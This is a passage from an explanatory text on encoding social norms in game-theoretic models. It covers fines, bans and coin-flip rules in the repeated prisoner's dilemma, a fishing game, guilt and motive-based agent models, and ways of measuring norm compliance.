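To predict how the players will act, the software solves the game from the end, as in the earlier argument about a known last round. There are 16 possible third rounds, one for each way the first two can go. In each, both players defect and gain 3, so the software replaces the round with that result. The second round then has the original payoffs with 3 added to each, so both players defect again, and the same happens in the first round. Each player ends with 9, which matches the journal paper's result.

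Game theorists call such a solution a subgame perfect equilibrium. The strategies are in equilibrium from every point in the game, including points that the players never reach. A player therefore cannot rely on a threat it would not want to carry out.

### A fine

Suppose the designer attaches a fine F to defection and catches each defector with probability p. The expected fine is pF. Defection gains 3 whatever the other player does, so cooperation is dominant when

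pF > 3

A fine of 7 with a one-in-two chance of detection is enough, because the expected fine is 3.5. A fine of 31 with a one-in-ten chance is also enough, because the expected fine is 3.1. In both cases, the two players cooperate in every round, and each earns 18 over three rounds without paying a fine. This assumes that players care only about their average result. A player who dislikes risk might stop defecting at a somewhat lower expected fine.

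A fine that is too small leaves the players worse off than no fine. If F is 4 and p is 1/2, the expected fine is 2, so both players still defect. Each expects 1 point a round, compared with 3 without the norm. The designer could return the fines to the players, but would have to do it in a way that does not reward defection.

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains a player 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so cooperation is dominant only if the expected fine exceeds 2. If the expected fine is between 1 and 2, each player does best to defect against a cooperator and cooperate with a defector. The two pure equilibria are then the outcomes in which one player complies and the other does not.

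In the Action Situation Language, the fine is a control rule:

```
rule(ipd, control, 1,
  if does(P, defect)
  then [fines(P, M) withProb 0.5,
        fines(P, N) withProb 0.5]
  where [fines(P, N), {M = N + 7}]).
```

A defector's total fines rise from N to N + 7 half the time and otherwise stay at N. The second file needs a starting total of 0 and a line stating that no player can have two totals. At the end of the game, the user subtracts each player's fines from its payoff.

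A rule that changes `payoff` directly has to restate the whole payoff for the round. If it only subtracted the fine, it would set a new value for the defector's payoff with priority 1. The default rule that pays the players for the round also sets that value, so the interpreter would find a contradiction and ignore the default rule. Defectors would then earn nothing for the round, whether or not anyone caught them. Cooperation would be dominant even with a fine of a hundredth of a point, and the designer might wrongly conclude that tiny fines work.

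A designer might also want a caught defector to lose its earnings on top of the fine. Montes and colleagues illustrate this kind of punishment, in which the penalty replaces the usual consequences of the action. Against another defector, defecting would then earn 3 with probability 1 − p and −F with probability p, while cooperating would earn 0. Cooperation is dominant when p(3 + F) > 3. If the probability of detection is 1/2, the fine has to exceed only 3, compared with 6 when the defector keeps its earnings.

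When the designer turns the norm into a control rule, the "must not" in the original statement is lost, because nothing in the tree marks defection as forbidden. To a player who cares only about its average result, a fine of 7 half the time is the same as a fee of 3.5 for a licence to defect. The tree cannot show whether a player who defects has broken a norm or paid for a licence. To measure compliance, the designer has to record violations separately, for example with a control rule that counts them.

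### A ban on the third defection in a row

Montes and colleagues' own first norm for this game is regimented. Two control rules count how many times in a row each player has defected, and a choice rule with priority 1 removes "defect" when the count reaches 2. In a three-round game, the ban can take effect only in the last round, and only against a player who defected in both earlier rounds.

The payoff formula makes the result easy to work out. Over three rounds, a player's total is

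9 − 3 × (own cooperative moves) + 6 × (the other's cooperative moves)

Each player wants to cooperate as little as possible, and the ban requires at least one round of cooperation. The player doesn't care which round it is. A player who cooperates in round one can defect in the next two, and a player who defects in the first two has to cooperate in round three. Neither player can change how often the other cooperates, since the ban depends only on each player's own record. Both therefore cooperate exactly once. Each loses 3 by cooperating and gains 6 from the other's cooperation, for a total of 9 − 3 + 6 = 12. Each would earn 9 without the ban and 18 with full cooperation.

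The journal paper gives the same total of 12 for both players. In its equilibrium, each player cooperates in round one with probability 1/2. A player who defects in round one cooperates in round two with probability 1/2, and otherwise has to cooperate in round three. Each player has three rounds to choose from, so the game can end in nine ways. The paper's table mistakenly gives a probability of 1 to the ending in which both cooperate in round one. The other eight probabilities add up to 3/4, so the correct figure is 1/4.

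Because the players are indifferent about when to cooperate, the even odds in the paper are only one equilibrium. Any other odds would also be an equilibrium, and so would a fixed plan to cooperate in round two. The software looks for one equilibrium in each round and reports it. In this game, every equilibrium gives both players a total of 12.

Whether Alpha and Beta cooperate in the same round affects equality during the game. If they do, their totals never differ, and the average Gini equality over the three rounds is 1. If Alpha cooperates in round one and Beta in round three, the totals go from (0, 9) to (3, 12) to (12, 12), and the average is −0.07.

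The ban helps because each forced cooperative move lowers one player's payoff by 3 and raises the other's by 6. Both players would choose the ban over no ban, but each would prefer to be exempt from it. If the ban applied only to Beta, Alpha would earn 15 and Beta 6.

The ban recovers only a third of what the players lose by defecting. The share is about the same in longer games, because players can still defect in two rounds out of three. In ten rounds, each would cooperate three times and earn 39, compared with 30 without the ban and 60 with full cooperation. The ban would have no effect in a two-round game.

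### A coin flip between two defectors

Montes and colleagues' second change applies only when both players defect. A fair coin flip now decides which player gets 9 and which gets 0, whereas before each got 3. Their example is two countries that both keep polluting. Extreme weather eventually damages one, and the other gains from its rival's loss.

This rule concerns consequences and doesn't require, permit or forbid anything, so nobody can comply with it or violate it. In the code it has priority 2, and another rule with that priority restores the players' right to defect three times in a row.

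The coin flip raises the expected payoff from mutual defection from 3 to 4.5. Compared with cooperating, defecting now gains a player 4.5 on average against a defector and still gains 3 against a cooperator. Defection therefore remains dominant, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma because both players would prefer the 6 they get from mutual cooperation. The journal paper also finds that both players defect in every round. Its tree for this case has only two rounds, and the final totals are (18, 0) with probability 1/4, (9, 9) with probability 1/2 and (0, 18) with probability 1/4.

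Every round of mutual defection now gives one player 9 points and the other nothing. The players are tied half the time after two rounds, but they can't be tied after three, because 27 points awarded 9 at a time can't be split equally. The average Gini equality over three rounds is −0.33. Without the coin flip it would be 1, because the two defectors would always be tied.

The coin flip also makes a fine less effective. To make cooperation dominant, the expected fine now has to exceed 4.5. If it is between 3 and 4.5, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

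The following table compares the rules over three rounds. The equality score for the ban uses the odds in the journal paper.

| Rules | What both players do | Each player's expected total | Average Gini equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | always defect | 9 | 1 |
| Fine with pF > 3 | always cooperate | 18 | 1 |
| Ban on a third defection in a row | cooperate once | 12 | 0.52 |
| Coin flip | always defect | 13.5 | −0.33 |

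The coin flip has a higher expected total than the ban, but it gives each player a one-in-eight chance of ending with nothing, whereas the ban guarantees both players 12.

### The fishing game

The prisoner's dilemma has no natural surroundings and its players are identical. To show what else the language can describe, Montes and colleagues coded Robert Axelrod's norms game, in which a monitor can give up some of its own payoff to punish defectors, and a fishing game that Ostrom and two co-authors first analysed by hand in 1994.

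Two fishers, Alice and Bob, start on the shore, and each chooses one of two fishing spots. Spot 1 is worth 10 and spot 2 is worth 5. If both go to the same spot, each decides whether to stay or leave for the other one. If they make the same choice, they meet again and fight. The winner gets the spot and the loser loses 6. A fisher who moves between spots loses 2. *A Computational Model of the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework* (Montes, 2021) lists the full code, in which Alice has strength 5 and speed 5, and Bob has strength 3 and speed 8. A fisher's chance of winning a fight is proportional to strength, so Alice wins five times in eight.

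Montes and colleagues then add two sets of rules. Under "first in time, first in right", fishers who choose the same spot race to it, and each fisher's chance of winning is proportional to its speed. The winner has to stay and the loser has to leave. Under "first to announce, first in right", a randomly chosen fisher announces a spot before anyone leaves the shore. If the announcer goes there, it is certain to win any race for it.

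In *Enabling Game-Theoretical Analysis of Social Rules* (Montes, Osman and Sierra, 2021), the fishers fight about half the time without any added rules. The most likely ending is a fight over spot 1 that Alice wins, with a probability of 0.31. The race rules end the fighting, but both fishers still head for spot 1, and Bob wins the race with probability 0.62. The announcement rules also end the competition. The announcer chooses spot 1 and goes there, and the other fisher goes to spot 2. Montes, Osman and Sierra (2023), in *A Computational Model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development Framework (Extended Abstract)*, again present this as an example of rules that improve outcomes.

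However, the result for the game without added rules does not survive a check by hand. Suppose both fishers are at spot 1. Their expected payoffs, with Alice's first, are:

| | Bob stays | Bob leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Alice stays | 4, 0 | 10, 3 |
| Alice leaves | 3, 10 | −1.1, −3.9 |

Whatever Bob does, Alice does better by staying. Bob can work this out, and he does better to leave and take 3 than to stay and expect 0. In the published solution, Alice stays with probability 0.82 and Bob always stays, so this can't be an equilibrium. Alice would gain by staying every time, though only by about 0.2 points. The software searches for equilibria numerically and may have stopped near one without reaching it.

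This small error changes the whole prediction. If Bob knows that he would have to leave spot 1, he expects 3 from going there and 5 from going straight to spot 2. Alice does best at spot 1 whatever Bob chooses. So Alice takes spot 1, Bob takes spot 2, and nobody fights:

| Rules | What the fishers do | Chance of a fight | Expected payoffs | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added rules, as published | mix their choices | 0.51 | | about 9 |
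| No added rules, by hand | Alice takes spot 1, Bob spot 2 | 0 | Alice 10, Bob 5 | 15 |
| First in time | both race to spot 1 | 0 | Alice 5.7, Bob 7.3 | 13 |
| First to announce | announcer takes spot 1, the other spot 2 | 0 | announcer 10, other 5 | 15 |

With these numbers, there is no violence even without the added rules, but the rules change who gets the better spot. Without them, the stronger fisher gets it. The race favours the faster fisher, and the announcement rules give the spot to whoever wins the draw. The race also wastes 2 points because the loser has to travel.

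The original point about violence does hold for fishers who are more evenly matched. Staying to fight is better for Alice than leaving only if she wins more than nine fights in sixteen. If both fishers had the same strength, each would expect 2 from fighting and 3 from leaving. Neither would then have a dominant choice at spot 1, and in one equilibrium they would sometimes fight there. The case for the added rules therefore depends on the fishers' relative strength. A user could test this by changing two numbers in the first file.

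### Limits of the approach

In this language, players do not see each other's moves within a round, but afterwards everyone knows everything that happened. A designer therefore can't model a defector who escapes notice, or a player who can't tell whether its partner defected or was unlucky. In the fine above, p is the chance that the authority catches a defector, but the other player sees the defection either way. Montes and colleagues propose adding a fifth type of rule to control what each player knows. They also note that the engine applies boundary and position rules only once, at the start, so a community cannot expel a member or change anyone's role during the game.

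The trees also grow very fast as rounds are added. A dilemma of n rounds has 2 × 4ⁿ − 1 nodes, which is 127 for three rounds and over two million for ten. Norms that involve chance make the trees grow even faster. With the fine, each round has nine possible results instead of four, because a lone defector may or may not be caught and two defectors may be caught separately. Three rounds then have 729 endings, compared with 64 without it, and ten rounds have about 3.5 billion. Montes and colleagues point out that several processors could build different branches at the same time.

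Much of this growth comes from storing the same state many times. After ten rounds of the basic dilemma, there are over a million paths but only 121 different pairs of totals. A program that merged identical states, as in the transition systems of Sierra and colleagues, would need far less computation for this game. It would still have to keep states separate if a norm applies to them differently, such as a state in which a player has just defected once and one in which the player has just defected twice.

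The engine also misses a cooperative equilibrium in games with no fixed last round. If each round has a fixed chance of being followed by another, two self-interested players can sustain cooperation when that chance is at least 1/2. But such a game has an endless tree, so the engine has to cut it off. The cut creates a last round, and the engine works back from it to defection in every round. A designer might therefore decide that a norm is necessary in a game where the players could have cooperated without one.

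All the published examples also assume that players calculate their best action correctly and expect others to do the same. Real players may not. The two players in the RAND experiment sometimes cooperated, although this method would predict that they never do. The engine doesn't depend on any assumption about how players choose, so a user could replace the Nash equilibrium with a different model of behaviour. But the accuracy of the result for a norm depends on that model, and in the fishing game even a slight departure from the exact solution changed the predicted outcome from peace to violence.

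Montes and colleagues distinguish regulations, which change the situation a person faces, from precepts, which guide what the person does in it, such as the five precepts of Buddhism. They deliberately limit the language to regulations. Suppose Alpha refuses to defect because it regards betrayal as wrong. The designer has no rule type for this, since defection is still on Alpha's list of actions and still gives it a payoff 3 higher.

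## Writing a norm into the player's motives and reasoning

A designer can still model Alpha's refusal to betray a partner by changing Alpha instead of the game. The simplest way is to suppose that breaking the norm "do not defect" feels bad to Alpha, and that avoiding the feeling is worth d points to it. If Alpha has this feeling whenever it defects, cooperation is dominant when d is more than the 3 points it gains by defecting.

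In the arithmetic, d works like a fine that Alpha always pays. But nobody has to catch Alpha, and the cost leaves its points unchanged. If d is 2 and Alpha defects alone, it holds 9 points and feels as if it held 7. The designer therefore needs two sets of numbers. The points determine scores such as Gini equality, and the agent's own valuation of each outcome determines what it does. (Designers of learning agents can put a similar cost into the reward the agent learns from.)

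Such a penalty is commonly called guilt. *The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (2023) describes guilt as making defection less attractive, and cites a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment in which inducing guilt made previously uncooperative players more cooperative. But a player who always feels guilty about defecting is easy to exploit. If d is 6 for Alpha and 0 for Beta, Alpha cooperates even when certain that Beta will defect, so Beta gets 9 and Alpha gets 0 in every round.

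A norm can also multiply a motive instead of adding to it. *DINO model* (Batzke, 2023) simulates a three-person prisoner's dilemma in which an agent's personal norm multiplies its intention to act by a factor between 1/2 and 2. Such a norm can strengthen or weaken an intention but can't create one, whereas a large enough d can make any player cooperate.

### A cost that depends on the other player

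Suppose instead that Alpha and Beta feel the cost only when they defect against a cooperator. With d = 6, the outcomes are worth the following to them, with Alpha's value first:

| | Beta cooperates | Beta defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha cooperates | 6, 6 | 0, 3 |
| Alpha defects | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, because a player who switches to defection gets 3 instead of 6. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches to cooperation gets 0 instead of 3. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt.

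Which action is better for Alpha depends on what it expects. Let q be the probability that Alpha gives to Beta's cooperating. Defecting gains 3 points for certain and brings an expected cost of qd, so Alpha cooperates when

q ≥ 3/d

When d is 6, Alpha has to think cooperation is at least 50% likely. The threshold rises to 75% when d is 4 and falls to 25% when d is 12. If d is less than 3, even certainty would not be enough.

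The same formula applies when only some agents feel the cost and nobody can tell who they are. If a share s of the agents feel it and the rest always defect, anyone can expect a cooperation rate of at most s. With d = 6, cooperation among those who feel the cost is therefore possible only if they make up at least half the population.

In another equilibrium, each player cooperates with probability 3/d. Oddly, the more players dislike betrayal, the less they cooperate in this equilibrium. But a player who believes the other's probability of cooperating is even slightly above 3/d would cooperate for certain, so 3/d is better understood as a tipping point than as a forecast.

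In this table, how bad Alpha feels about defecting depends on what Beta does, but it could also depend on what Alpha thinks Beta expects. Alpha might feel worse about defecting against a partner who was counting on cooperation than against one who expected betrayal. An ordinary payoff table can't record this, because the same pair of actions would have different payoffs under different beliefs. Psychological game theory allows such payoffs, and *Social norms and cooperation* (McCannon, 2018) uses it to model a preference for complying with norms. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, without communication or sanctions, this preference can lead the model's players to cooperate some of the time, and a strong enough preference makes cooperation a pure equilibrium.

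McCannon builds on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which a social norm exists when people have beliefs about what others will do and comply provided those beliefs are favourable. In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri says that norms transform games such as the prisoner's dilemma. "Transform" is a better word than "solve" because the conditional cost turns a game with one equilibrium into a game with two, and the players still have to end up at the better one. When measuring compliance, universal defection is therefore not evidence that nobody accepts the norm, because each player may be willing to follow it but expect the others not to.

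### What people give up to follow a rule

In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) used online experiments with 14,034 participants to measure people's willingness to follow a rule when doing so cost them money. Each participant started with 20 money units and lost one every second until they had moved a circle across the screen to a finishing line. A red traffic light stood on the way. The instructions said the rule was to wait for green, but nothing stopped participants from going through on red. Waiting cost about half the money. Participants acted alone and anonymously, and going through on red hurt nobody.

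Of the participants who went straight into the task, 70% waited, compared with 58% of those who first had to answer questions about how the money worked. When a grey area and a cross replaced the traffic light, 60% waited, so the familiar setting does not explain the result.

In a further experiment, 159 people said what they would do if various shares of other participants had obeyed. About 20% would wait however few others did, 34% would never wait, and 31% would wait only if enough others did. The other 15% gave answers with no such pattern. Those who would always wait behave as if they feel a cost larger than the price of waiting, whatever others do. The 31% behave like players with a conditional cost, and we can estimate its size from their answers. By the same reasoning as for 3/d, someone who starts to wait when 40% of others do has a d of about 2.5 times the price.

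The task also separates two motives that the prisoner's dilemma combines. A player who cooperates only with cooperators may be following a norm that others follow, or may simply not want to hurt someone who has been kind. At the traffic light there is nobody to hurt, but many people still based their choice on what others did.

Gächter and colleagues then added other motives one at a time. In this series, 55% of participants waited in the basic task. When jumping the light also cancelled a one-dollar donation to the Red Cross, 61% waited. Adding a 10% chance of losing all the money made almost no difference, but with a 90% chance, 78% waited. Most of the compliance therefore did not depend on a sanction. Obeying a pointless rule is not the same as cooperating, but the rule-followers were also more likely to be conditional cooperators in a social dilemma.

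### Four motives in one formula

A cost d represents the strength of a motive but not its content. Mintz and Fu (2024), in *How norms shape the evolution of prosocial behavior*, write out four motives and compare them. A player cooperates with probability x against another who cooperates with probability y, and chooses x to maximise

(1 − v) × p(x, y) + v × f(x, y)

Here p(x, y) is the player's own expected payoff, f is a formula for the motive, and v is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the player gives the motive. With payoffs of 9, 6, 3 and 0, p(x, y) = 3 − 3x + 6y. The third column below shows the formulas applied to these payoffs, and the last shows the result of the original simulations across many versions of the dilemma.

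| Motive | f(x, y) | Player's best choice | Cooperation in simulated populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compassion | p(y, x) | cooperate if v > 1/3 | spreads in many games |
| Universalizability | p(x, x) | cooperate if v > 1/2 | spreads in more games |
| Reciprocity | exp(−(x − y)²) | cooperate less than the other, or not at all | never spreads |
| Equity | exp(−(p(x, y) − p(y, x))²) | as for reciprocity, but with a closer match | never spreads |

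A compassionate player also counts the other player's payoff. Cooperating lowers its own payoff by 3 and raises the other's by 6, so cooperating is worthwhile when 6v > 3(1 − v), or v > 1/3. Under universalizability, an idea from Immanuel Kant, a player considers what it would get if everyone acted as it does. If both players switched from defection to cooperation, each would gain 3, so v has to exceed 1/2. In this game, both motives work exactly like a loss d that the player always feels, where d is 6v/(1 − v) for compassion and 3v/(1 − v) for universalizability.

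Reciprocity rewards a player for matching the other player. But because the formula squares the difference, a player who falls slightly short loses almost no reward, while every reduction in x saves points. The best reply is therefore always a little less cooperative than the other player. With v = 0.9, the best reply to a full cooperator is to cooperate with probability 0.83. If two such players take turns adjusting to each other, the probabilities then fall to 0.66, 0.49, 0.31, 0.14 and finally 0. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium for any v below 1.

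Equity depends on the difference in payoffs instead of actions, but in this game the payoffs differ by exactly 9 times the difference in cooperation, so the formula becomes exp(−81(x − y)²), a sharper version of reciprocity. Cooperation falls to 0 in smaller steps.

That slide depends on how the formula measures unfairness. Mintz and Fu mention the plain difference in payoffs, −|p(x, y) − p(y, x)|, as another way to write equity. With that formula, a player whose v is above 1/4 would match the other exactly, and mutual cooperation would be an equilibrium. Their other reason for the failure would still hold, though. Mutual defection would also be an equilibrium, because neither reciprocity nor equity gives anyone a reason to be the first to cooperate among defectors.

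In the simulations, players who earn more points leave more descendants, whatever their motives. Compassionate players give up points, so it is surprising that compassion can spread. It can spread because moderately compassionate players, in some games, cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. This supports the first cooperators to appear and holds back the defectors. For example, with payoffs of 1, 0.7, 0.6 and 0, players behave this way if v is between 0.3 and 0.6.

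With payoffs of 9, 6, 3 and 0 there are no such players, because defecting gains 3 against either kind of opponent. Players above the threshold always cooperate and those below it always defect. Compassion would make cooperation the best choice for those who feel it, but they would die out because defectors earn more. With the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player with v between 0.2 and 0.4 cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators, because defecting gains more against a cooperator.

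Mintz and Fu suggest that universalizability does better than compassion because it produces a wider range of these middling players. Their formulas do not support this explanation in the game with payoffs of 1, 0.7, 0.6 and 0, where the range for universalizability runs only from 0.75 to 0.86. The simulations may well be right, but universalizability must do better for a different reason.

### Arguing about whether to comply

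All the players so far treat the norm as one more quantity to weigh. Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017), in *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, want an agent to consider what a norm is for, so that it can recognise when to break it. Their agent has a model of states and joint actions in which each transition is labelled with the values it promotes or demotes. These labels supply arguments, which in the prisoner's dilemma might include "defect, because that promotes your own gain" and "do not defect, because that demotes trust". An argument defeats one that it attacks unless the agent ranks the attacked argument's value higher. Agents with different rankings can therefore justify different actions.

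Their main example is the British law requiring drivers to keep left. Suppose a stationary obstacle blocks one driver's lane, a vehicle is approaching in the other lane, and both drivers could stop safely. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which gives 25 joint actions. The values are each driver's progress and safety, and the safety of pedestrians.

- If our driver continues or slows down, it obeys the law and hits the obstacle, which is bad for its progress and its safety.
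- If it stops, it obeys the law and stays safe but makes no progress.
- If it changes lane, it breaks the law. The result is a head-on collision if the other driver continues or slows down, and only a delay for the other driver if that driver stops.
- If it mounts the pavement, it breaks the law and endangers any pedestrians.

The law is meant to promote progress and safety, but every way of obeying it here is bad for at least one of them. If a vehicle is approaching, most drivers would still put safety first and stop. If the other lane is empty, changing lane promotes progress at no risk. It is then better than either stopping or mounting the pavement, so the agent works out both that it should break the law and how to do so.

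A designer could write in an exception for parked cars, but Bench-Capon and Modgil argue that nobody can list every exception in advance. They give the example of bollards that keep vehicles out of a park for the safety of its visitors, but also keep out an ambulance when a visitor has a heart attack. Sanctions and guilt have a similar fault, since they also discourage justified violations. A driver who felt a large enough d on crossing the line would wait behind the obstacle indefinitely.

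For this method to work, the agent needs an acceptable ranking of values, because an agent that ranks its own progress above everyone's safety can justify pulling out into traffic. Bench-Capon and Modgil propose taking rankings from court decisions, or from fables and parables written to teach them. A ranking also doesn't represent how much is at stake, so it cannot express that an hour's delay might justify a risk that a minute's delay would not. They note that representing degrees needs further work.

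There is also a case for agents that do not look for exceptions. In *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026) ask why people capable of flexible judgement bind themselves to categorical rules, even when deciding case by case could give better results. They propose that rigid rules help societies deal with ambiguity about who is failing to cooperate. In the repeated dilemma, Beta sees only that Alpha defected. If good reasons excuse defection, Beta has to judge whether Alpha had one, and Alpha has an incentive to invent one.

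### Emotions and habits

Criado, Argente and colleagues (2013), in *Human-inspired model for norm compliance decision making*, combine several motives in one agent. It plans car journeys for a user, and has to decide whether to respect a norm that requires drivers to slow down in heavy rain. The agent rates its willingness to comply from −1 to 1, as a weighted average of three numbers:

- self-interest, or how well compliance fits the user's desires
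- expectations, or how much the user wants to avoid the sanction or gain a reward
- emotions, which combine shame at breaking the norm with fear or hope about what would follow

In the worked example, the user wants to show off a fast car in a crowded area, so self-interest is −0.9. Fines there are low, so expectations are 0.25. Shame equals the importance of the norm, which the traffic authority has set at the maximum of 1, and fear of an accident is also 1. The model combines two positive emotions a and b as a + b − ab, which gives 1 here. With equal weights, self-interest, expectations and the combined emotion average 0.12, just above the threshold of 0.1, so the agent decides to comply.

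The decision to slow down only gives the agent a desire with a strength of 0.29, which has to compete with the user's desire for speed, at 0.9, when the agent chooses a plan. The formula for fear also ignores how likely a consequence is when there is only one, because it weights each consequence by its probability and then divides by the total probability. In the example, fear is 1 with a 25% chance of an accident, and it would still be 1 if the chance were 1%.

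Criado and colleagues compared seven types of agent over 1,000 runs with random norms and goals. Agents with only emotions obeyed the most norms. The researchers explain that this follows from the design, because shame in this model can only favour compliance. Agents with only self-interest or only expectations chose to violate about as many norms as they chose to obey. The experiment shows how the model behaves but did not test whether people behave the same way.

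People often comply with norms automatically, without any such calculation, as Bicchieri points out. Hoeft et al. (2025) draw a similar contrast with economists' models, using the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's view that a legal norm simplifies a decision rather than adding a consideration to it. On this view, d misrepresents what a norm does, even if it predicts the right action.

Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010), in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*, built agents that can stop calculating whether to comply with a norm. At first, such an agent complies with a norm of cooperation only if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 30%. Once the norm seems important enough in the agent's society and the calculation has had the same result enough times, the agent complies without calculating. It continues to watch how others behave, and starts calculating again if the norm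 appears to be losing importance.

In their simulation, 100 agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs and could then give up 1 unit to take 4 from a defector. Some were internalizers of this kind, and others learned which action earned the most. When one experiment made punishment impossible after step 600, cooperation remained stable where there were many internalizers. It did not where there were few, because the other agents' defections soon made the norm seem unimportant. Andrighetto and colleagues do not recommend a population made up only of internalizers, because without some agents who still calculate, the rest would be slow to notice that a norm had disappeared.

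### The objection to simple games

Bench-Capon objects to using simple two-player games to study norms because people rarely play them as the standard theory predicts. The longer paper with Modgil cites a review of 131 dictator games, in which one player divides a sum of money, a review of 37 papers on the ultimatum game, in which a second player can reject the division, and a study of fifteen small-scale societies. In all of them, people acted differently from purely self-interested players. Bench-Capon and Modgil conclude that Nash equilibria cannot plausibly justify the norms that real societies have.

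This evidence counts more against the assumption that players are purely self-interested than against the games themselves. Researchers gathered it by having people play such games, and a designer can keep the payoff table and drop the assumption. *Aversion to norm-breaking* (López-Pérez, 2008) does this by modelling players who dislike breaking norms. The model is meant to account for four experimental findings: many people cooperate against their material interest, they do so reciprocally, they punish unkind behaviour, and earlier play affects their choices.

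But if the modeller can choose a motive freely, it can fit any behaviour. If Alpha cooperates, d must be above 3, and if it defects, d must be below 3. The motive explains behaviour only if its strength, measured in one task, predicts what players do in another. The correlation between waiting at the traffic light and conditional cooperation is modest initial evidence that it does.

Games can also show what problem a norm solves, even if their players are unrealistic. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit used them this way, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*. The prisoner's dilemma, for example, explains why two agents might want a norm, whether or not real people would need one.

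The objection is stronger where it concerns what the games leave out. The prisoner's dilemma offers only one way to break the norm, whereas the driver could change lane or mount the pavement, and mounting the pavement is far worse. The games also leave out what an action means, so two actions with different meanings could have identical payoffs. In the fable of the ant and the grasshopper, the ant works all summer and then refuses to feed the grasshopper, who played. If the only values are life and pleasure, the ant is letting the grasshopper die for the sake of a feast. When Bench-Capon and Modgil add justice as a value, the refusal becomes a punishment for idleness.

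### What each encoding requires

| Encoding | What the designer has to know about the agent | What it can explain |
|---|---|---|
| Cost always felt | the size of d | compliance when nobody is watching |
| Conditional cost | d, and what the agent expects of others | why the same agent complies in one group and not in another |
| The four motives | the weight v and the exact formula | how one concern leads to different actions in different games |
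| Value-based argument | the agent's ranking of values and its model of the situation | when and how it breaks a norm, and its reasons |
| Emotions | its desires, the three weights and the threshold | why it obeys some norms and not others |
| Internalized norm | its experience of compliance and punishment | why compliance can outlast punishment |

Watching an agent comply is rarely enough to tell why it complies. Suppose Alpha always cooperates with an agent that always cooperates. Guilt, compassion, a conditional loss of utility and habit would all produce the same record.

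A designer can tell some of them apart by changing the partner. If Alpha knows that its new partner always defects, an unconditional cost or compassion still gives it a reason to cooperate, but a conditional cost does not. Changing the payoffs distinguishes others. If the payoff for a lone defection rises from 9 to 12, defecting against a cooperator gains 6 instead of 3. An agent with a d of 5 would start to defect, while one that had stopped calculating would keep cooperating, at least for a time.

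## Comparing strategies by compliance and by value

Changing an agent's partner can help to show why it complies, but it also changes how many chances the agent has to break a norm and how many points it earns. To compare strategies fairly, a designer has to test them against the same partner and count violations in the same way. Montes and Sierra used three strategies for Alpha in their 2020 experiment with the repeated dilemma:

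- **Tit-for-tat:** Alpha repeats Beta's action from the previous round.
- **Mostly cooperate:** Alpha defects if both agents defected in the previous round, and otherwise cooperates.
- **Mostly defect:** Alpha cooperates if both agents cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects.

In the first round, Alpha cooperates with probability 1/2 whichever strategy it has. Beta ignores the past and cooperates with probability q in every round.

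The names "mostly cooperate" and "mostly defect" are too mild. Under mostly cooperate, Alpha defects only after a round in which it also defected, so once it has cooperated it cooperates for the rest of the game. Under mostly defect, once Alpha has defected it never cooperates again. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, call this second rule Grim Trigger. They distinguish reactive strategies, which depend only on the other player's last move, from memory-one strategies, which can also depend on the player's own. By that definition only tit-for-tat is reactive, although Montes and Sierra describe all three of their strategies that way.

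### Against a partner that flips a coin

Suppose Beta cooperates half the time. Its cooperation is worth an average of 3 points a round to Alpha, so by the payoff formula Alpha earns an average of 6 points a round minus 3 times the share of rounds in which Alpha cooperates. In the long run that share is 1/2 for tit-for-tat, 1 for mostly cooperate and 0 for mostly defect. The last two columns give violations per round for two different norms.

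| Alpha's strategy | Mean payoff | Personal gain score | "Never defect" | "Do not defect on a partner who has just cooperated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mostly cooperate | 3 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly defect | 6 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under "never defect", tit-for-tat's compliance is halfway between that of the other two strategies. Under the second norm, it complies perfectly because it defects only after Beta has defected, so it does as well as an agent that always cooperates. Reporting that tit-for-tat "complies half the time" therefore tells the reader very little unless the norm is named.

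For "never defect", the ranking by compliance is the reverse of the ranking by personal gain, and the ranking by equality differs from both. Beta's mean payoff is 4.5 against tit-for-tat, 7.5 against mostly cooperate and 1.5 against mostly defect, so over a long game Gini equality approaches 1, 0.14 and −0.2 respectively. Mostly cooperate breaks neither norm in the long run, but it leaves Alpha with less than half of what Beta has. Tit-for-tat keeps their payoffs equal by breaking "never defect" in half the rounds.

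These are long-run figures, and in a ten-round game the opening coin flip still affects the scores. An agent playing mostly cooperate defects about once on average before its play stabilizes, and one playing mostly defect cooperates about once. Their violation rates for "never defect" are then 0.1 and 0.9, and their gain scores are −0.27 and 0.27.

### Rounds, occasions and whole games

"Never defect" applies in every round. The second norm applies only when Beta cooperated in the previous round, which happens half the time when Beta flips a coin. The Mostly defect strategy breaks the second norm in half of all rounds, but every time it applies. Counting violations per round or per round where the norm applies gives the same ranking here, because Beta cooperates equally often whatever Alpha does. Against a partner that reacts to Alpha, the choice of measure can reverse the ranking.

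Let Beta play tit-for-tat for ten rounds, starting with cooperation. One version of Alpha plays mostly defect and happens to open with a defection, so it defects throughout. Another cooperates except in rounds 5 and 10. For the norm against defecting on a partner who has just cooperated, their records are:

| Alpha | Violations | Occasions | Per round | Per occasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects in every round | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
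| Defects in rounds 5 and 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.25 |

Per round, the constant defector looks twice as compliant as the occasional one because its first defection ended Beta's cooperation. That left it with only one more chance to betray a cooperator, which it took. The rate per occasion is a better guide to how an agent treats a cooperative partner, but here it rests on a single case, so a designer should also report the number of occasions.

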